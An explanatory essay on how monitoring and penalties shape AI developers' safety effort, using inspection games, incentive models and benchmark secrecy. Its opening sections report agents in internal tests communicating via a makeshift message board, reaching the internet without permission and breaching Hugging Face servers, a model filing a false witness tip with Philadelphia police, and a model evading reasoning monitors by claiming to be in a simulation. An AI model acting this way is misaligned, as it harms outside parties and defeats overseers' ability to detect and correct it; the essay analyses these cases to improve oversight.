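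After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If people had spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million, the work would have taken about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 people working for a year. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, a second stage leaves about 50 agent transcripts a week for researchers to read, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A few people can read that many, but the low number is reassuring only if the second stage discards few genuine cases.

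### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. This was not a failure to monitor a product in use, but staff still had to notice signs of trouble and decide how to respond, as they would with a product. Their actions are also unusually well documented. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

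| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
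| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | Security staff opened an incident and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping tests, linked the agents to the breach on 20 July and made this public on 21 July |

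By the time of the 19 July alert, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The alert helped OpenAI stop further damage, including to its own systems, but it came too late to prevent much of Hugging Face's loss. Acting on the 27 June alert, which came two weeks before the attack peaked, could have prevented most of it.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning. They covered many of its main training runs and a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. They therefore covered none of this incident, even though the company's average coverage may have been high. The similar gap in Anthropic's filters for contractor chats lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web.

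OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably the best available estimate of what the missing coverage was worth, but it may be too high. OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident, so the monitors of early July might have given less warning. A day's warning would also have been useless if the person on call had again let the test continue.

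Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its three main incidents. One set of classifiers would have blocked all three. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the third, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that claim as true. Three cases are too few to establish a monitor's recall, because a monitor that catches only 37 per cent of such incidents still has a 5 per cent chance of catching all three.

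OpenAI has since required reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Now, after one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Whether such a rule is sensible depends on the cost of a pause. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in lost work but saves $10 million in a real emergency. Staff should then pause whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1 per cent. The monitor in the earlier example, with one genuine flag in 126, falls just short of that, so it makes sense to apply the rule only to severe alerts. A second piece of evidence can change this. If another team has independently reported something that is 100 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm, the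 chance rises from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. OpenAI had such a report from late May, and passing it on to the people who handled the later warnings would have taken almost no effort.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how bad the mistake was. Its public summary says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the full technical report says "could have". The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects to the weaker wording and argues that nobody should dismiss models messaging each other or reaching the internet. That seems right about the late-May observation, which concerned things the agents were not allowed to do. The June decision is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff received and how many were false alarms.

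### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents from its tests and internal use. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

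The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. So it took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it came from the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, so faster reporting would have shortened it by nine days at most.

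A form submission is hard to flag because most are harmless, and a monitor designed to detect hacking isn't built to pick one out. Anthropic found these cases only after it extended its review beyond cybersecurity tests.

The value of catching the tip sooner depends on the harm such tips do. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*), but the police thought it serious that an AI system had posed as a witness, and pointed to the grieving families behind such cases. In the formula, *H* is the average loss from all such tips, including those that a spam filter would let through. If one tip in twenty got through and wasted $5,000 worth of detectives' time, *H* would be $250, not counting any distress to the family. Paying people to find such tips at $420 each would not be worthwhile,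 but an automatic block that costs a few cents per form would be.

Anthropic has now built such blocks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that they stopped all the disclosed cases when the company tested them, though Anthropic already knew about these cases. Anthropic also ended the testing process that had produced the tip, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and began to fix training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions. None of this undoes the July tip, but it should make similar incidents rarer. The baseline formula holds *q* fixed, so it assigns almost no value to discovering the tip, even though the discovery helped prompt all these changes.

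## When does the prospect of detection make developers more careful?

A developer has a reason to be more careful when the penalty it expects for each harm exceeds the cost of preventing that harm. Penalties imposed by mistake weaken this reason, as does any sign that monitoring will stop once results look good.

### Comparing the cost of care with the expected penalty

The basic reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. They commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money elsewhere. More frequent convictions or heavier punishments make offences less attractive, so fewer people commit them.

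A developer rarely decides to cause a harm in the way that a thief decides to steal. It decides how much to spend on prevention, and some harm remains at any level of spending. Suppose its model would cause *q*₀ harms a year with no mitigation, and that spending *e* reduces the number to

*q* = *q*₀ × exp(−*e*/*k*)

Here exp is the exponential function, and *k* is the amount of spending that prevents about 63 per cent of the harms. Spending *k* again prevents the same share of the rest, so the first dollars prevent the most harm. A small *k* means harm is cheap to prevent.

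The developer pays *e* for mitigation and expects to lose *pF* for each remaining harm, so it wants to make *e* + *pFq* as small as possible. One more dollar of mitigation prevents *q*/*k* harms and therefore saves *pFq*/*k* in expected penalties. The developer keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

*q* = *k*/(*pF*)

The first dollar the developer spends saves it *pFq*₀/*k*. If that is less than a dollar, spending anything would lose money, so the developer spends nothing until *pF* exceeds *k*/*q*₀.

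Suppose *k* is $1 million for the AI system that causes 1,000 harms a year, and the developer loses $10,000 each time someone catches a harm. The threshold *k*/*q*₀ is then $1,000 per harm, and the expected penalty exceeds it once *p* is above 10 per cent.

| Detection probability | Developer's spending on mitigation | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | $0 | 1,000 |
| 20% | $0.69 million | 500 |
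| 30% | $1.10 million | 333 |
| 60% | $1.79 million | 167 |
| 90% | $2.20 million | 111 |

Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 10 per cent does not change the developer's conduct, but raising it from 10 to 20 per cent halves the number of harms. A payer who tried a weak monitor first might conclude that this developer does not respond to monitoring, when a somewhat better monitor would have worked. Above the threshold at which the developer starts to respond, each further percentage point prevents fewer harms than the one before.

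Deterrence can be worth far more than catching harms. In the baseline calculation, raising detection by ten percentage points saved $500,000 a year. Here, raising it from 10 to 20 per cent prevents 500 harms of $10,000 each, or $5 million in total, and costs the developer $690,000. But a developer whose harms are five times as expensive to prevent would not respond until *p* passed 50 per cent.

Only the product *pF* matters in this model. A 30 per cent chance of losing $10,000 has the same effect as a 3 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Becker noticed that if offenders behave like this, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine them heavily, because detection uses up people and equipment, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Taken to its extreme, this argument would justify a tiny monitoring budget.

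Economists have found many reasons not to rely on very large penalties and rare detection. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, mention several, including offenders' limited wealth and the money they may spend on avoiding detection. A start-up with $5 million in the bank cannot pay a $100 million penalty, so the larger threat deters it no more than a $5 million penalty would. Rare detection also gives up the savings from catching harms in time. Becker's model leaves out these savings because a conviction comes after the damage.

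Offenders may also care more about the chance of getting caught than about the size of the penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believed this, and that two studies of seven felonies usually found the same pattern. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. These findings are weak evidence about companies, but they are a reason not to replace monitoring with the threat of larger penalties.

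### Penalising careful developers by mistake

Monitors make mistakes, so a developer loses *F* with probability *f* in a case where its model did nothing harmful. The developer's incentive to prevent each harm is (*p* − *f*)*F* rather than *pF*, because the harmless case that takes the harm's place can still bring a penalty.

Suppose *F* is $20,000, *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1. A harmful case costs the developer $12,000 on average and a harmless one costs $2,000, so the incentive is the difference, $10,000. Eliminating false positives would raise it to $12,000, as would raising *p* to 0.7 while *f* stayed at 0.1. A more sensitive monitor could weaken the incentive if it also produced more false positives. If *p* rose to 0.7 but *f* rose to 0.25, the incentive would fall to $9,000.

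Larger samples help to separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a regulator penalises any developer if more than 1 per cent of its sampled responses are harmful. One developer's true rate is 1.2 per cent and another's is 0.8 per cent. With a sample of 1,000 responses, the regulator would penalise the worse developer about 65 per cent of the time and the better one about 18 per cent, so *p* − *f* is 0.47. With 10,000 responses, the figures are about 96 and 1 per cent, and *p* − *f* is 0.95. The larger sample doubles the incentive to get below the limit, even though the penalty is the same.

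False positives also affect whether a careful developer stays in business. The automated monitor in the earlier example flagged 800 harmful interactions and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the developer had to pay $10,000 per flag, it would pay $8 million a year for the harmful interactions and about $1 billion for the harmless ones. Its incentive to prevent each harm would hardly change, because *f* is only 0.1 per cent, but few companies would offer the service on those terms. Someone therefore has to review the flags before any penalty is charged, so deterrence depends on review, the most expensive part of monitoring.

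In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study rules meant to keep non-compliant providers out of the market and compliant ones in, when the regulator can judge only from a limited sample. They prove that a rule can do both only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10 per cent for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 4 and 14 per cent, and another has 14 and 4, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, has an error rate of 9 per cent for both groups and passes without improving either model. A regulator can tighten the rule to prevent this, but will then exclude some compliant providers.

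### When the inspector also responds

In practice, *p* depends on people with their own incentives, although we have treated it as fixed so far. A customer who has reviewed a developer's logs for a year and found nothing may decide that another review would waste money, and the developer may expect this.

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which a developer and an inspector each act without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the developer gains 2 by violating a rule but incurs a penalty of 10 if the inspector checks. When the inspector checks 20 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 2, the same as the gain, so the developer has no reason to prefer violating or complying. Suppose also that the inspector loses 1 by checking and gains 4 by catching a violation. Checking is then worthwhile only if the developer violates the rule more than 25 per cent of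 the time.

The only stable outcome is for the inspector to check 20 per cent of the time and the developer to break the rules 25 per cent of the time. If violations were rarer, the inspector would stop checking, and the developer would again gain from breaking the rules. More frequent violations would lead the inspector to check every time, so the developer would do better to comply.

If the penalty doubles to 20, checking 10 per cent of the time is enough to cancel the developer's gain, so the inspector checks half as often. Violations stay at 25 per cent because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect": heavier punishment leads to fewer inspections instead of fewer crimes. But halving the cost of a check would halve violations to 12.5 per cent. If this theory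 is right, making probes cheaper would reduce violations more than making penalties heavier.

False alarms increase misbehaviour here too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a pair of AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. In the paper's formula, if a catch adds 10 to the auditor's payoff and an audit subtracts 2, the solver misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when false alarms carry no penalty. If each false alarm subtracts a further 6, the solver misbehaves 50 per cent of the time, because misbehaviour has to be more likely before an audit is worthwhile.

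Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards as the two models learn, so that neither settles into exploiting the other. They used this method to train a coding system built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reduced hallucinations (wrong answers that the model presents as right) by up to 52 per cent. Training changes an AI model's behaviour directly, so this result is weak evidence of how a company would react. But it suggests that whoever sets the penalties should expect to revise them.

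### Promising to keep checking

An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to a checking rate in advance. If it announces a rate of 21 per cent and the developer believes it, the expected penalty for a violation is 2.1, which exceeds the gain of 2, so the developer always complies.

This promise greatly reduces the inspector's losses. Suppose an uncaught violation does 6 worth of damage and a caught one does 2, so a catch is worth 4. Without commitment, the inspector loses an average of 1.5 per round to damage and checking combined. With commitment it loses 0.21, all of it spent on checking a developer that never violates. Heavier penalties also become useful again. With a penalty of 20, the inspector can promise a checking rate just above 10 per cent, which halves the cost of checking.

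The earlier formula *q* = *k*/(*pF*) relies on such a promise because it treats *p* as fixed while the developer decides what to spend. The promise is hard to keep because every check of a compliant developer looks wasteful. An official who cuts the checks after two clean years saves money at first, and a developer that doesn't notice has no immediate reason to behave differently. But the deterrence disappears once the developer notices the cut, or sooner if it expected one.

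*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection, since an inspector can announce its strategy openly and a violator cannot. But inspectors often have a fixed number of visits, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses the case where the other side can count them. If the inspector uses a randomising device whose odds the other side can verify, the other side complies while any visits remain and violates once they run out.

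Suppose an auditor can make one visit in twelve months, the developer wants to violate once, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful violation. The auditor's best plan is to start with a 1 in 13 chance of visiting in the first month and raise the chance every month until it visits. Under this plan, the auditor still has an 85 per cent chance of using its visit before the final month, and the developer can then violate safely. A penalty nine times the gain lowers that chance only to 52 per cent. The auditor would do better to decide whether to visit by a separate random draw each month, with no fixed total, but it would then need enough money for a year in which many visits came up.

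Automation makes it easier to keep such promises. An automated monitor keeps running after a year of clean results unless someone switches it off, whereas an audit team has to ask for its budget again. OpenAI's new rule on reasoning monitors is such a commitment, but the company set it for itself and could drop it. A contract with a customer or auditor would be harder to abandon quietly.

### Do penalties really make no difference?

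Researchers have tested on people the surprising claim that heavier penalties leave violations unchanged. Rauhut (2009) introduced an experimental design for this in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*. Rauhut and Junker (2009) then ran two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig for *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Some participants could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points per theft, an inspection cost 5, and an inspector who caught a thief received 10. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15.

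According to the theory, inspectors should have checked 83 per cent of the time under the light penalty and 20 per cent under the heavy one, with thefts at 50 per cent under both. The heavy penalty did reduce inspections, as predicted, but it also reduced thefts, and by more. Under the heavy penalty, inspectors still checked more often than predicted, which helped to deter the thieves. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people do not fully think through each other's incentives. Companies with lawyers and economists may behave more as the theory predicts than these participants did, though the staff who do the inspecting may not.

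*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) challenges the claim in a different way. In its simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better than they are instead of calculating what to do, and this produces cycles. When crime rises, inspecting becomes more worthwhile and spreads. Crime then falls, fewer inspectors bother to inspect, and crime rises again. In a small population, one of these swings can, by chance, eliminate crime entirely, leaving no criminals to copy.

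Very heavy penalties suppress crime, and so do penalties barely above the gain from crime. Crime is most common when penalties are in between. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering, and the result depends on how common crime was at the start.

There are few frontier developers and few auditors, so chance could matter among them too. But in these simulations a strategy that has died out never returns, while a developer can invent a new way to break a rule without having seen another company do it. So the experiments are better evidence that penalties deter. They also support part of the original theory, because heavier penalties made people inspect less.

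### Paying inspectors who find nothing

Inspectors may lose interest in checking even if they are paid for each violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this could happen in a regulatory market, a proposed system in which AI companies must hire private regulators that the government licenses. In the paper's model, a regulator can be high-quality, which costs it 1, or low-quality, which costs nothing extra but detects no unsafe work. Companies see their regulator's quality before they decide how careful to be. A high-quality regulator is therefore like an inspector who has committed to checking.

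Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Companies with a high-quality regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. A low-quality regulator also catches nobody but loses nothing. Regulators learn to stop investing in quality, and companies learn that they can be reckless.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives," under which the government pays every regulator 1.2 per company and takes the money back if the regulator fails to detect unsafe work. The high-quality regulator keeps 0.2 after its costs, while the low-quality one, whose companies are reckless, keeps nothing. Regulators therefore have a reason to invest even if they never catch anyone.

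This works only if the government finds out what the regulators miss. With a payment of 1.2, a low-quality regulator would keep 0.6 on average if the government discovered half of the misses, and would do better than a high-quality one. The government has to discover more than 83 per cent of the misses to prevent this, so it needs a good monitor of its own. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme requires governments able to monitor AI companies independently. A larger payment would lower the required share, but they find that very generous payments lead to over-regulation.

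In the model, companies race to build a new AI capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. If skipping it makes a company 1.5 times as fast, society prefers safe work once the risk of disaster passes 33 per cent. Without regulation, companies choose safe work only when the risk passes 78 per cent. Regulators can bring the companies' choice close to society's with a detection rate of about 0.6. At lower rates, companies take risks that society would reject, and at higher rates they work slowly even when society would rather have the product sooner.

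The monitor described at the beginning would reach a detection rate of 0.6 only if staff followed up every correct flag. That target applies only when regulators slow the companies they catch to half the speed of safe ones, and milder penalties would call for better detection. The basic model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues include large harms to outsiders, over-regulation matters less and higher detection rates become worthwhile. They admit that nobody knows in advance what rate real regulators would achieve, and that governments might find out too late to change course.

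### Customers who pay for safety

Fines and lawsuits are only part of *F*. Customers can also make a developer more careful by paying more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. When the model causes an accident, the companies bear the financial and reputational costs, and the provider bears none. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

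The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates an access fee with each customer. A safer model saves the customers money, and the provider receives part of that saving through a higher fee. Each customer can then do further safety training before competing for travellers. If the provider invests more in safety, the customers invest less, but total investment in safety does not fall.

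The provider may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement costs $600,000 and saves each of ten customers $100,000. If the provider receives half of the savings through higher fees, it gets $500,000 and loses $100,000, although it and its customers together would gain $400,000. The customers would be better off paying the provider more, but each negotiates separately. With 20 such customers, the provider would receive $1 million and would make the improvement.

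In this model, fines for accidents and minimum safety requirements both increase investment in safety. Both also reduce profits, and very strict requirements may drive the provider out of the market. The size of the response depends on how easily spending reduces accidents. Tsoy assumes that accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, so they fall more slowly than under the exponential formula. If quadrupling the data only halves the number of accidents, doubling the cost of each accident reduces the number by about 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the exponential formula.

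Customers will pay only for safety that matters to them. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot misleads a traveller who complains, but it may never hear about a fraudster who used the same chatbot to write convincing emails. Monitoring can turn some hidden harms into costs that customers notice, and so increase what they will pay to avoid them. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, so the model is most useful for frequent, fairly small failures. For harms that fall mainly on strangers, *F* has to come from a source other than customers.

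### When a monitor finds very little

A monitor that deters well may find almost nothing, and so may a useless one. Buechel and Muehlheusser examine an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector catches. Suppose people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between zero and the size of the penalty. If the inspector catches 20 per cent of offenders, 80 per cent of people offend, so it catches 16 in every 100 people. If it catches 80 per cent, only 20 per cent offend, and it again catches 16. An inspector who earns money only for catches will choose the 20 per cent rate, since it produces the same number of catches with less work.

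The developer with 1,000 potential harms a year poses the same problem in a more extreme form. Since *q* = *k*/(*pF*), the number of harms that people catch is *pq* = *k*/*F*, which does not depend on *p*. Raising the detection probability from 20 to 60 per cent cuts the number of harms from 500 to 167, but people still catch 100. A payer who judged the better monitor by the number of harms caught would see no improvement, even though it had prevented 333 harms.

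Better data can separate the possible explanations for a low count:

| Why the monitor finds little | Deliberately planted failures | Harm in a random sample that experts review | Harm where the developer knows there is no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses most harm | It misses most of them | High | Equally high |
| It deters harm | It catches most of them | Low | Higher |
| There was little harm to begin with | It catches most of them | Low | Equally low |

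Planted failures are the cheapest of these tests, but they cannot show whether monitoring deterred unsafe behavior or the system was safe all along. The experts who review the random sample must not use the monitor's flags to choose what they read. They may find harm that a developer has concealed from the monitor.

A sudden improvement in the monitor can also help show whether the developer responds to detection. If *p* rises from 30 to 60 per cent overnight, the developer has no time to react, so catches jump from 100 to 200 a year. If catches later fall back to 100 while the monitor still catches planted failures at the new rate, the developer has probably become more careful. If catches stay at 200, the developer has not responded. The expert sample is still necessary because concealment could cause the same fall.

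Comparing monitored with unmonitored use is the most direct test of deterrence, but it leaves some users unprotected. A payer can limit the damage by introducing the monitor in stages, adding products in random order and telling the developer which ones it covers. For a few months, experts can then compare the harm in products that have the monitor with the harm in those that don't have it yet.

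## What happens when developers can satisfy the measure without reducing the harm?

Developers put their effort into whatever the monitor measures, so total harm can rise while measured harm falls. The deterrence calculations above assumed that penalties apply to the harm that matters, but a monitor usually measures some kinds of harm much better than others. A developer that responds strongly to penalties may therefore reduce the well-measured harms and neglect the rest. Monitoring AI is harder still because the developer's own decisions affect how much a monitor can observe.

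### A measured task and an unmeasured one

In the standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when the employer can measure only some parts of the job. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may raise those results but make pupils less curious. If the parts of the job compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. The harder the rest is to measure, the weaker that reward should be.

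Suppose a coding agent would delete 1,000 files a year without permission and write 1,000 security flaws into its users' software if its developer did nothing. A monitor can count deletions easily, but a flaw may stay hidden for years. The developer has $3.2 million to divide between the two problems, and, as in the earlier formula, each $1 million spent on a problem prevents about 63 per cent of the remaining cases. At first the developer expects each deletion to cost it as much as each flaw, so it divides the money equally and 200 of each remain. Its customers then begin to penalise deletions more heavily.

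| Penalty for a deletion, relative to a flaw | Spent on deletions | Spent on flaws | Deletions | Flaws | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 times | $2.3 million | $0.9 million | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 16 times | $3.0 million | $0.2 million | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| 25 times | $3.2 million | $0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |

The developer keeps moving money towards reducing deletions until the penalty multiplied by the number of remaining harms is the same for both problems. With a fourfold penalty, that happens at 100 deletions and 400 flaws. Customers who look only at deletions see an 80 per cent improvement from the top row to the bottom row, although the total number of harms has more than doubled.

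If each deletion did four times as much damage as a flaw, the fourfold penalty would be right. Penalties cause trouble when they reflect how easy a harm is to count instead of how much damage it does. The example also assumes a fixed budget. A developer that could hire as many good safety engineers as it wanted would work harder on deletions without neglecting flaws. A penalty on deletions also helps with flaws when it leads to work that reduces both, such as building a better automated reviewer for everything the agent does.

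Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the case where the employer can measure only one of two tasks. The best reward for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 4 and the ratio is one half, then *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) is 3 − 2 = 1. If *B*₂ rises to 6, the expression is zero, and the employer should not reward the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

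Customers can't remove all of a developer's incentives, because the developer loses business after a publicised failure whatever the contract says. They can pay for a rough measure of the neglected harm, for instance by having experts search a random sample of the agent's code for flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to some workers and the unmeasurable ones to others. A developer could do this by giving the people who work on security flaws a budget that nobody may spend on deletions, though customers would struggle to check that the budget stayed separate.

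### Meeting the minimum and stopping there

A customer may also rely on requirements that are easy to check, such as documentation or access for auditors. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that meets such a requirement but does too little to reduce the harm. The customer in the model, who deploys the product, can monitor it after buying it, but by then changing supplier may be expensive.

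The developer moves first. It chooses how auditable to make its system, written *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also chooses its mitigation, *e*. In their worked example the system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm without mitigation, and *e* is subtracted directly from that chance:

*q* = 0.6 − *e*

The deployer sees both choices. It buys the system if *t* is at least 0.2, a minimum set by procurement rules, and then decides how much to monitor, *m*. If harm occurs, the chance that someone obtains usable evidence of it is

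*p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

Each of the three choices costs half its own square, so each further increase costs more than the last. If there is evidence of harm, the developer pays a penalty of 1 and the deployer can recover a share 1/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *s* is the cost of switching to another developer. The deployer recovers half of its loss when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. A deployer that has built its software and trained its staff around one model can't credibly threaten to leave, so it recovers little even if it proves that the model did harm.

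The developer always chooses the minimum auditability of 0.2. Going further would cost money and raise the chance of a penalty, and it would not win the sale, which the developer already has. The deployer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost more than it expected to recover. Burnat and Davidson work out the result for three settings, the last of which adds an independent audit that does not depend on the developer's cooperation:

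| Setting | Switching cost | Audit strength | Deployer's monitoring | Developer's mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The socially best level of mitigation is 0.60, because even the last step up to that level costs less than the harm it prevents. When switching is hard, the developer mitigates at well under half that level while still meeting every formal requirement. Someone obtains evidence of a harm 20.5 per cent of the time. With the required auditability alone, that figure would be 18.1 per cent, so the deployer's monitoring adds only 2.4 percentage points. Making switching easier more than triples the monitoring and cuts expected harm by about 27 per cent.

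In this model, the developer mitigates for two reasons. Less harm means fewer penalties, and a safer product leads the deployer to monitor less, which produces less evidence of the remaining harm. The second reason depends on the deployer being able to see how much the developer has mitigated, and real customers rarely can. Without this second reason, mitigation in the middle setting would be about 0.27 instead of 0.33.

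The audit works differently. It adds its strength, written Δ, directly to the developer's exposure, so the developer expects to lose *p* + Δ for each harm instead of *p*. With Δ at 1, that comes to 1.18 even if the deployer does no monitoring. The developer would be willing to pay up to 1.18 for the last step of mitigation, but it has eliminated all harm by the time the cost reaches 0.60. The deployer then has no losses to recover, so any money it spent on monitoring would be wasted, and it stops. (An exposure of 1.18 can't be a probability. Burnat and Davidson treat it as an index of how much enforcement the developer faces.)

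The last setting combines easier switching with an audit, but in this example the audit alone would eliminate the harm. Any Δ above about 0.42 is enough, however hard it is to switch. For a deployer that finds it hard to switch, an audit half as strong would cut expected harm from 0.37 to about 0.19, while free switching without an audit would cut it to about 0.21.

A regulator could easily misread a small monitoring budget, which may mean that the deployer has given up or that it has nothing left to find. Monitoring is close to zero in the worst setting and exactly zero in the best one. The exact zero depends on this model's convenient assumption that mitigation can remove all harm at a finite cost. Under the exponential formula used earlier, some harm always remains, so the deployer would still have a reason to monitor a little. It would have another reason if the auditors might lose their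 funding after a few clean years, as in the inspection game.

The model also leaves out the cost of running the audit, so it can't be used to decide how strong an audit is worth buying. Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative and have not fitted them to data. They consider one developer over one period, so the developer can't build a reputation. Audits can become proxy compliance too. If the developer chooses what auditors look at, or can predict the date and prepare for it, Δ may be close to zero even if the report is long and expensive.

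Burnat and Davidson find that two other policies increase mitigation, as the audit does. One is mandatory incident reporting, if the reports reach the regulator in a form it can act on. The other is liability for the harm itself, regardless of what the developer's records show. Both add to the developer's exposure without relying on evidence that the developer controls, although a court would still need to find out that the harm had happened.

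### Keeping the test secret

Another possible remedy is to hide the measure from developers. Many AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, now keep some or all of their questions private. This should prevent developers from training on the answers. But in a simulation for *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that hiding questions sometimes makes a benchmark more misleading.

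The simulated market has six developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media and several kinds of funder. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. A model's ability is a list of six numbers, for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, and customers have their own weights. Developers never see the benchmarks' exact weights, so they infer them from their scores and decide what to invest in.

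Dave and colleagues ran the market in two ways. In one, language models planned for the developers, the regulator and the funders, with ten runs for each policy on secrecy. In the other, all decisions followed simple rules, with 50 runs per policy. For each benchmark, they compared a model's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark was supposed to measure. A large gap in either direction means the score is a poor guide for those customers.

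When language models made the plans, switching from fully public to fully withheld benchmarks shrank the gap on ten of the 13 and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the rule-based version, the gap changed in the same direction for 12 of the 13.

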